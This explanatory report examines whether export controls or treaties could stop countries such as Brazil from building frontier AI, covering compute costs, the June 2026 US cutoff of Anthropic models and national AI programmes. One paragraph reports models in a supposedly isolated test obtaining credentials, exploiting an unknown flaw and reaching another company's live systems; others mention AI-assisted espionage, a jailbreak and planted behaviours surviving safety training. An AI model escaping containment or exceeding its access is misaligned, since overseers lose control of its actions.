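# Could a regulatory regime stop other countries from building their own frontier AI?

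## What stopping a national AI programme would mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies in the United States and China build these models. Most other countries rent access to them or download those that developers release for free. Some governments now want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run and change without another state's permission.

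In August 2026, for example, Brazil's government announced about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) of AI investment, split between American and Chinese suppliers. It described the strategy as "not to depend on a single company, technology or country", as Ayres reported for Reuters. To prevent Brazil from reaching that goal, the United States could block the sale of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Alternatively, a group of states could agree to limit the most powerful AI and put pressure on any country that declined to join. Whether either course would work depends a good deal on what "prevent" means, and people in the debate use the word in several different senses.

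Here, a country's AI is "autonomous" when the country does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. Engineers more often call an AI system autonomous when it acts for long stretches without human direction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that used AI in this second way, which the American developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators gave a commercial coding agent an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations and stepped in at only a few decision points. They still had to check its results by hand because the model invented some of them.

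A model that can act alone is valuable to its owner and worrying to others, which affects who gets access to it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, ostensibly for cyber security reasons, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

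A country can be more or less independent of foreign AI suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, a definition a country could meet while using a lot of foreign hardware. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, treat sovereignty as a spectrum and conclude that almost no country could control every layer, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control how and where they run models, and on what data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A country that tries to train at that pace is the hardest case for any restriction.

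### What a frontier model requires

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the developer runs trillions of fragments of text through it, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights. It needs far less computing power per user than training does, so anyone who obtains the weights skips training, the most expensive step.

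Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, skilled staff, methods and money. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes roughly two years to build. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

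Staff and methods are harder to count. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, caution that large amounts of compute do not guarantee a powerful model, because training at this scale is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers. Leading developers can also keep their methods secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that, if nothing leaked, outsiders could learn only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier.

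Anyone hoping to restrict a national programme will find these inputs unequally easy to deny. Much of the text is on the public internet, and engineers can move. Advanced chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, and they have to sit in large buildings with large power connections. Their contribution is also something an outsider can estimate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the standard formula:

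training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × training time

The result is a number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual number format. Developers typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. A leading training run lasts two to four months.

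*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small language model that its developers present as sovereign, provides figures for the formula. The main training phase took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip, at 65.5 trillion operations per second, or 21 per cent of peak. Since 235,000 hours is 846 million seconds, that is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Later phases brought the total to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the whole job cost about €500,000. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run on its list of key findings, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 9,000 times as much.

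By the same formula, a country would need roughly 145,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days to match Grok 4. A country with a tenth of those chips could in principle train for 1,000 days, but the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, it would grow about 80-fold before the run finished. The Joint Research Centre reports a general belief that training runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year. Matching Grok 4 in a full year at 60 per cent of peak would still take about 26,000 H100s.

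These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. In 2025, the company used about half of its total compute to serve customers. A working national programme would therefore need considerably more chips than the formula gives.

### Four different aims

Suppose some states decide that Brazil should not have a frontier model. They might be pursuing any of these aims:

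- Prevention: Brazil never trains a frontier model of its own.
- Delay: Brazil trains one, but later than it otherwise would have.
- A gap: Brazil trains what it can, and its best model stays some distance behind the leaders' best.
- A ceiling: no model in Brazil passes a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It makes no difference whether Brazil trained the model, downloaded it or stole it.

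AI capabilities can spread while the leading developers stay ahead, and the reasons are mostly economic. Pilz and colleagues set out a simple model in which developers spend money on computation, and more computation improves performance. Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. This has two consequences. Any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Any fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and the largest spenders gain from it too.

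A regime can keep a country behind the leaders without limiting what it eventually builds. If chip controls held Brazil's training compute to one hundredth of the leaders', and the leaders' compute kept growing fivefold a year, Brazil would reach any given amount of compute a little under three years after them. A rival power might be content with that lead. For someone worried about a particular dangerous capability, the delay would probably be even shorter, because algorithms would improve in the meantime and reduce the compute that capability requires. The calculation ignores secret methods, which would lengthen the gap, and published weights, which could remove most of it overnight.

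If a treaty capped training compute for every country and the leaders stopped at the cap, the countries behind them could catch up without breaking any rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would also keep improving models under a fixed cap. Inspectors have no reliable way to check compliance with a limit on capabilities themselves. Tests can show that a model has a skill, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that it is not currently feasible to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Regulators can at least measure compute, so it serves as a proxy.

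Prevention looks like the most ambitious of the four, since it has to last indefinitely, but in one respect it may be the easiest, because most countries could not afford to train a frontier model even if every chip maker were eager to sell to them. The cost of training at the frontier has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, even as the cost of matching last year's models falls. A regime should not be credited with preventing a programme that the country could not have afforded anyway. High frontier costs do not make a ceiling easier to enforce in the same way.

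Delay is the least demanding goal for a regime, and its value depends on what others do with the time. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to meet dangerous capabilities first, which leaves time to build defences before those capabilities spread. They think this could work for software, where a stronger model can find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them. In biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that extra time helps much less.

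### Supplier controls and treaty regimes

Supplier controls are export restrictions set by countries that produce chips or models. The exporting country doesn't need the buyer's consent and accepts no limit on its own AI. Governments have mostly applied these controls to chips, though the June 2026 order extended them to models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, so a handful of governments can impose such controls quickly. However, customers who fear being cut off have a reason to look for other suppliers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model.

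Under a treaty regime, states limit their own AI development and accept checks on it. That would be a big change for the United States or China, which would have to give something up. For a country like Brazil, the effect depends on whether it joins. The treaty drafts generally rely on supplier controls against outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would let members withhold specialised hardware from states without a safety certificate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would build a chip agreement on existing export controls. If Brazil stayed out, it would be refused chips much as it would be under American controls alone,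 but by more countries. If it joined, it could expect to keep buying them on conditions it had helped negotiate.

### Why restrict national AI at all

Proponents of restriction give three main reasons, and each fits a different aim. One is misuse, such as using a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Trager and colleagues stress that such harm crosses borders, since a pathogen designed in one country could be released in another, and conclude that national regulation alone will leave gaps. This reason supports a ceiling, because the harm to victims is much the same whether the model was the best in the world or three years old.

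Another reason is loss of control, the possibility that a highly capable AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and that they cannot stop it. Finke lists outcomes up to human extinction among the risks that signatories might want to reduce. An incident in July 2026 gave this worry some support, although its meaning is disputed. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press said that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description, arguing that the models followed their instructions and that the people in charge had failed to contain them. On either reading, the danger exists wherever somebody runs a sufficiently capable model, including in the countries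 imposing the restrictions, so it is a much better argument for limiting every country's AI capabilities than for banning newcomers.

The remaining reason is military rivalry. A state that fears a competitor's AI-equipped forces mainly wants to stay ahead of them, which doesn't require stopping the competitor's programme entirely. Supplier controls suit this purpose well because they slow the rival while leaving the controlling state free to continue its own programme. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the controls are a safety measure or an attempt to keep an advantage.

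Critics of restriction see a different danger, the concentration of power. Tanner and colleagues describe governments as increasingly dependent on a few firms and jurisdictions. According to Epoch AI, five American cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. When the June 2026 order took effect, businesses and government users in allied countries lost their access without warning or any contractual remedy. If more countries owned capable models, no single government could cut them off in this way.

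The disagreement is partly about whether the danger grows with the number of owners or with the inequality between them. Each additional owner adds another chance of an accident, a theft or a reckless decision, but if there are only a few owners, everybody else depends on their restraint. Wider ownership would spread power more evenly among states but could concentrate it within them, because a national model belongs to a government or to a company close to it. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism and erode individual rights.

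## Why governments want AI under national control

A regime that keeps frontier AI to a few countries has to disappoint governments that want their own. Many people expect those governments to go on wanting it, for reasons that fit into four steps:

1. AI is becoming central to the economy and to defence.
2. A foreign supplier can withdraw it, degrade it or use it to monitor the customer.
3. States do not accept such exposure in functions they cannot do without.
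4. They will therefore seek AI under their own control, and any regime that denies it to them must hold back that demand for as long as it lasts.

European leaders were saying much of this before any of them had lost access to a model. In 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called AI a question of sovereignty and later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", according to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in early June 2026 that Europe could not rely on others for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a world order in which no single country can use AI to dominate the rest, which would be a reason for wider ownership even if every supplier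 were reliable.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) takes the argument furthest. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the essay just after the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June. He asks readers to assume that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that no ally can count on Washington for access. Any country without a frontier system then depends entirely on those that have one, so it needs its own almost regardless of what that takes. Leicht thinks people dispute only the assumptions, not this logic. But the logic also seems open to dispute, because a government that fears losing access might settle for less than a frontier model, such as a good open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running in a domestic data centre.

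### Who needs the best model

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, compares AI models to infrastructure such as electricity, because so many activities use them that a country without them falls behind. This is a reason to have capable models, but the essay says countries need frontier models only in fields where a small difference in capability matters, mainly national security and markets where the leader takes most of the business.

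In *Import Imperatives*, an essay written before the June cutoff, Leicht also argues that regulators and courts flooded with AI-written filings will need comparable tools to cope. He sees decent odds that competition in many industries will become more like high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to gain microseconds. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that an all-out race is worth it if the gap between models is a few percentage points. She told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models.

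The case for having the best AI should be strongest in defence. After the June cutoff, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the most capable models, used in drones and cyber security, now decide who wins wars. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) calls the US-Iran conflict, which began in February 2026, the first in which the American military has used frontier AI on such a scale. Gupta's opinion piece doesn't say which tasks the models performed, or whether weaker models could have done them. On this evidence, other states can't tell how much a few months' lead in AI is worth on the battlefield.

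Governments can also learn from the war that a supplier may withhold its service. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, agreed to a White House request to withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding area indefinitely, with exceptions made case by case. Gupta compares this to a 2022 incident in which Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there.

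Even the Pentagon has had a supplier try to restrict how it uses AI. Anthropic wanted to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI stepped in within hours, and by May the department had agreements with seven technology companies to put AI on its classified networks. A foreign military would be in a much weaker position. Gupta points out that Anthropic could challenge the designation in an American court, which a foreign customer could not expect to do if it lost service. The foreign customer also could not easily change suppliers, because nearly all the alternatives answer to the American or Chinese government.

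### Eighteen days without Fable

The June cutoff is the best-documented case of a government withdrawing a model from foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company thought the software flaws the jailbreak uncovered were minor and that other public models could easily find them.

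The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption from its order, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* noted that the order reportedly also applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

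The controls lasted 18 days. Before lifting them, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), but foreign customers had to wait. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Leicht thinks the harm to allies was accidental. He says the administration was worried about cyber security at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. If he is right, no ally could have protected itself by staying on good terms with Washington.

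Washington kept intervening after June. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that in late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving the British institute their unreleased models, and that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It had also drawn up a licensing framework for models but not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto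 AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Degradation is harder to document. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows a service or quietly makes it less accurate, and suggests that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a military strike. Gupta gives no example of a government doing this to an ally, but *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that providers already give different users different speeds and usage limits, so a government could apply pressure in small steps. It also cites reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government, on a trip to Japan, that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. A government that can grant access as a favour could presumably also withhold it.

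A foreign government can monitor a country's AI use without cutting off its access. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, and the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 paper that this put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it may have data to hand over. Switching to a Chinese provider would not solve the problem, since Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with state security services.

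Hardware can also become a bargaining tool. Gupta reports that geopolitics helped decide which countries received early deliveries of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025.

Governments spoke strongly about the cutoff but acted fairly cautiously. Macron warned that "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if somebody could switch them off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said there was a need to "build out and diversify", Chan reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

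Yet by the start of July the European Union was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access to American models, and an Emirati minister wanted trusted partners to help set the controls. These governments were mostly trying to get better terms from the supplier, while taking some precautions against losing access.

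### Dependence that states already accept

The third premise is false as a general rule. Only a handful of countries build engines for modern fighter aircraft, and the rest buy them. India bought Rafale jets from France although France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment. India therefore needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. The European Union gets 70 per cent of its cloud computing from foreign suppliers. States dislike this dependence, but they accept it when the alternative is expensive or worse.

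Supporters of the premise can answer that AI is different because a supplier can cut off access at once, whereas a fighter engine will run for some time after the manufacturer stops sending parts. Leicht observes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, and the events of 12 June support him. But his point applies only to models that customers reach over the internet. Like the engine's owner, a country that has a model's weights and the chips to run them can keep using what it has, though it will miss later improvements.

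Satellite navigation is a closer comparison, because the operator can withhold the signal. Russia, China and the European Union built their own systems to avoid depending on America's GPS. Most other countries did not, but an ordinary phone now uses several systems at once, which gives its owner a good deal of protection if one of them is withheld.

Distrust can last a long time without leading to independence. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June cutoff with the reaction to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a "European internet", and customers looked for alternatives to American technology. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.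 Yet thirteen years after the leaks, the EU still buys most of its cloud computing abroad. Governments will probably always want sovereign AI, but they may not want it enough to pay for it.

### Stated ambitions and actual spending

About 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to Kerry. The table lists what five of these countries have announced and what their efforts depend on, based on details from Chatham House, Gupta, Nolan and *Against Comparative Advantage*. In the programme names, "foundation model" means a general-purpose model that others can build on.

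| Country | Programme and money | Models and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $75 billion for sovereign AI, announced in June 2025 | A national foundation model project using Nvidia chips leased from Korean cloud companies |
| United Arab Emirates | $200 billion commitment to AI infrastructure | A one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's Stargate project |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with more than 38,000 AI chips; investors pledged $200 billion at a 2026 summit | Foreign chips throughout; about 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers |
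| Japan | National Foundation Model Initiative, with support from SoftBank, Sony and Honda | Partnerships with Nvidia to speed up adoption and domestic development |
| France | A strategy to become an AI "powerhouse"; the French developer Mistral was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion in June 2026 | Mistral's models, which lag behind their American counterparts |

South Korea has the most ambitious stated aim, with its lead strategist wanting "full-stack" sovereignty, so that no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. South Korea's $75 billion is large for a country of its size, but OpenAI would spend as much on computing power in 18 months at its 2026 rate. The United Arab Emirates has more money but has chosen to host American computing capacity, and its own K2-Think model is built on a Chinese model. Modi presented India as a creator of AI at a summit, and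 India joined Pax Silica on the summit's last day.

The European Commission's technology package, published nine days before the cutoff, aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years. That seems closer to what a frontier programme would need, but it covers chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI, and the Commission had yet to confirm where the money would come from. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

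Britain has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). In November 2026, its Sovereign AI fund invested in a company that designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026) and in one that makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). Neither investment pays for training a frontier model.

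Chatham House reviewed national strategies and found that only the United States and China aim to dominate the frontier. It considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for them, because AI supply chains cross too many borders. Other governments want their own AI for several reasons, many of which do not require a frontier model. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION serve languages that foreign developers tend to neglect. Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model that outsiders can inspect. Authoritarian governments may want to control what a model tells their citizens. A modest model on the scale of EngGPT2 is enough for all of these purposes, and most proposed regulatory regimes would have no reason to stop a country from building one.

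### Import or build

Before the cutoff, Leicht advised middle powers to import frontier AI and described three risks of doing so. A supplier might raise its prices, so a country should be able to switch to another. It might run short of computing power and serve other customers first, so a country should buy from several providers and keep some data centres at home. Or it might cut the country off altogether. Leicht thought middle powers could not remove this last risk at a tolerable cost, and recommended secure domestic facilities for the most sensitive uses and an allied developer somewhat behind the frontier as a fallback. He warned against treating such a developer as a future leader, because a government that believes its national champion is catching up will put off negotiating for access until it is too late.

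In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a serious attempt at the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. No middle power could afford that alone, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. About $275–300 billion would pay for data centres and some 3 million Blackwell-class chips, and staff would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on what he calls bribes, such as energy subsidies, to keep voters from turning against the project. He admits that his hardware figures could be off by a lot. He also expects Washington to consider blocking the chips, and suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold the chip-making machines that American companies need. *Against Comparative Advantage* is sceptical of such threats because they work only if the countries issuing them can endure American retaliation.

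Leicht sees little point in a cheaper version. If the United States locks down its best models, a developer a few months behind can no longer study or copy them, and a second-best model is no help where small differences decide the outcome. If there is no lockdown, importing is cheaper. The June order fits neither case. It covered two models and lasted 18 days, while Anthropic's older models stayed available. A somewhat weaker domestic model would be quite useful during an interruption like that, but much less useful in a permanent lockdown, because the leading companies would be using their best models to develop the next ones and the gap would grow. The value of a fallback therefore depends largely on how long governments expect a cutoff to last.

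*Against Comparative Advantage* defends the fallback with an example from the steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building an integrated steel mill. The country had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand, steel-making needed a lot of capital and skilled labour, and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. Because of that advice, the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan to the new company, POSCO. The government went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and in 1985 its costs were lower than those of its Japanese rival. The essay concludes that a country can create a comparative advantage by investing in one, and that experts who look only at present strengths will miss this.

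The POSCO example shows that today's ranking need not be permanent, but it is a weaker guide to frontier AI. One success is little evidence of how often such bets fail. Steel technology also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, while the AI frontier is moving much faster. And Japan supplied much of POSCO's money and technology, even though it was the competitor POSCO would undercut. A country building a rival to American models under American export controls could hardly expect the same help. The essay proposes national laboratories that would improve the best open models rather than compete at the frontier. They would provide a service no foreigner could switch off and give a country more leverage when it negotiates for American AI.

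### What governments are asking for

The evidence suggests that governments outside the United States and China want assured use, meaning the ability to keep running good models whatever a foreign company or government decides. They are paying for data centres, local-language models and national AI companies, and bargaining for access to frontier models. None of the five programmes in the table has close to the resources that Leicht thinks frontier training requires, and he expects that nobody will attempt his project.

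A treaty that capped only the largest training runs would not affect most of this demand. Chip controls are more likely to conflict with it, because a country needs advanced chips to run models as well as to train them. Spending also shows what governments want at today's prices and level of trust in their suppliers. If cutoffs became frequent, or a war showed that the side with slightly older models loses, some governments that now want assured use might decide that only a frontier model of their own would provide it. Leicht wonders who would join his coalition "after another Fable episode or two".

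## What Brazil is building and how far it is from the frontier

Brazil is one of the governments paying for assured use. The top priority of its national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 (the PBIA, from its Portuguese initials) is more computing power inside the country. Science minister Luciana Santos says that 60 per cent of Brazil's processing happens abroad, as quoted in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026).

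In September 2025, Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing created a commission to set the technical requirements for an AI supercomputer (LNCC, 2025). By August 2026 the government wanted two machines, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced the package of about 2.3 billion reais on 20 August.

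### One American machine and one Chinese

Just over half the money, 1.276 billion reais over five years, is for a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro. The national research and education network will develop it with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The government plans to use it mainly for large language models, both general and sector-specific, including a national model in Portuguese, according to China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026). The centre should start operating in July 2027 if Huawei can supply the chips.

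The other machine, worth about 1 billion reais, would be in a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east. Companies, universities and public bodies would share it. Brazil is choosing the supplier by tender, but officials told Reuters they expected Nvidia to win, and the science minister told a newspaper much the same. Nvidia would need an American export licence to deliver the machine, a requirement that began in November 2026.

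The computer planned for Macaíba has a target of 7,200 petaflops. Brazil's most powerful machine today, Santos Dumont, has 27 petaflops, though the two figures may be for different number formats. Santos said the new computer would be among the ten most powerful in the world. That seems possible only if the ranking excludes the big technology companies. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and the Macaíba target is equivalent to about 7,200 H100s.

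Buying from both countries serves the government's aim of not relying on one supplier. If Washington refused a licence, the Rio project could go ahead, and if Huawei failed to deliver, Brazil might still have the Nvidia machine. But Brazil would depend on each supplier for different things, because the two computers would be poor substitutes for each other. Engineers have to adapt software written for one company's chips before it runs well on another's.

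The tender gives Brazil some protection against a supplier that changes its mind. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the technical terms issued in August by the foundation that handles the laboratory's purchases, requires a perpetual and irrevocable licence for the essential software. Bidders must also show that a model trained on the machine will run on somebody else's hardware, since public bodies and the armed forces may want to run the national model elsewhere. FACC disqualifies any bidder that cannot show this. These clauses would help Brazil keep using a machine it already had, but they would not help it get the next one, and it would still rely on the manufacturer for spare parts.

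To address that problem, Brazil's government is backing a partnership with about 70 countries to develop chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard that nobody has to license. It expects development to take 10 to 15 years, and the partners would still need a factory capable of making advanced chips.

### A tender without a date

FACC planned to open the bids on 8 October 2026, then postponed to 4 November. On 29 October it cancelled that session to revise the specifications, without setting a new date. Bidders must get 35 working days once FACC republishes the documents, which probably pushes the choice of supplier into 2027 (Queiroz, 2026, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*). The winner may then take up to 520 days to deliver, so Brazil might receive the machine in 2028 or even 2029.

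The government also wants the purchase to support local industry, which is part of the difficulty. The original rules gave 70 per cent of a bid's score to technical quality and 30 per cent to price. An amendment cut the weight of price to 10 per cent and gave the other 20 per cent to production in Brazil. Queiroz points out that a company can meet the local production rules by assembling servers in Brazil while a foreign manufacturer still designs and controls the AI chips inside them. The winner must also provide some computing capacity before the main machine is ready, but the documents do not clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil.

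The presidential election added a different risk. *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) warned in early October that the next president could undo the project. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, had not made clear what he would do with it.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.78 per cent to 48.22 (Santos, 2026, *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted*). Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (PBS News, 2026) describes chaos at some polling places. If the result stands, Lula begins his new term on 5 January 2027 (Silva, 2026, *Brazil’s Lula Starts Fourth Term 5 January*).

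His victory makes it much less likely that Brazil will drop the project, but FACC suspended the tender four days after the vote for technical reasons that would have existed whoever had won. Funding could also become a problem later, because the draft contract makes payments depend on transfers from Finep, the state agency that funds innovation, and the right made large gains in Congress. Finep's agreement to provide 960 million reais runs until August 2030, which leaves little spare time if delivery slips to 2029.

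### Brazilian models so far

Brazil already has its own language models, in a loose sense. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI made its early Sabiá models in 2023 by further training existing foreign models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a study of language models for the global South, finds that most models announced as "national" or "sovereign" are made the same way, by adding a comparatively small amount of local data to a model from elsewhere.

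A country that adapts a foreign model can run it without permission and change it to some extent, but it inherits the original developer's choices. The developer's training data largely determines what the model knows and which opinions it reflects. *Inherited Weights* cites evidence that behaviours planted during the first training can survive later safety training, which might worry a defence ministry more than a school.

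Cost is another reason to start from scratch, or at least to replace the tokenizer, which splits text into the units companies charge for. The same content takes more units in some languages than in others. In the study, a tokenizer built from Portuguese text was cheaper than every global tokenizer for most Latin-alphabet languages of the global South.

The cultural case for a Brazilian model is fairly weak, because foreign models already handle Portuguese and much of the culture. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested existing models on questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and collected 270,900 answers. Without special training for Brazil, the models outperformed Brazilian students and were nearly perfect on humanities questions about subjects such as the novelist Machado de Assis and the country's constitutional history. A national model would therefore mainly offer control. Vilela's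 report leaves open whether the model planned for Rio would be trained from scratch or start from somebody else's weights.

### What a billion reais buys

The Macaíba budget allows a rough estimate of the largest model Brazil could train from scratch. The budget is 1 billion reais, or about $193 million at the exchange rate of the August announcement. The estimate assumes that an H100 costs $31,000, the whole machine works on one training run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The table shows the result if all or half of the money goes on chips.

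| | All the money on chips | Half the money on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 6,200 | 3,100 |
| Training compute in 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025), 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26 times as much | 52 times as much |
| Largest possible run at the biggest known site (2026), 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 240 times as much | 480 times as much |

The 2025 comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The 2026 figure is an upper estimate of what a leading company could do this year. It assumes that the owner of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents mentioned above uses all of them for one training run, on the same terms as the Brazilian machine. A company would probably reserve some for experiments and customers. But if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it has reached nearly the same figure. A gap of about 240 times is therefore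 a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2026, though the true gap could be considerably larger or smaller.

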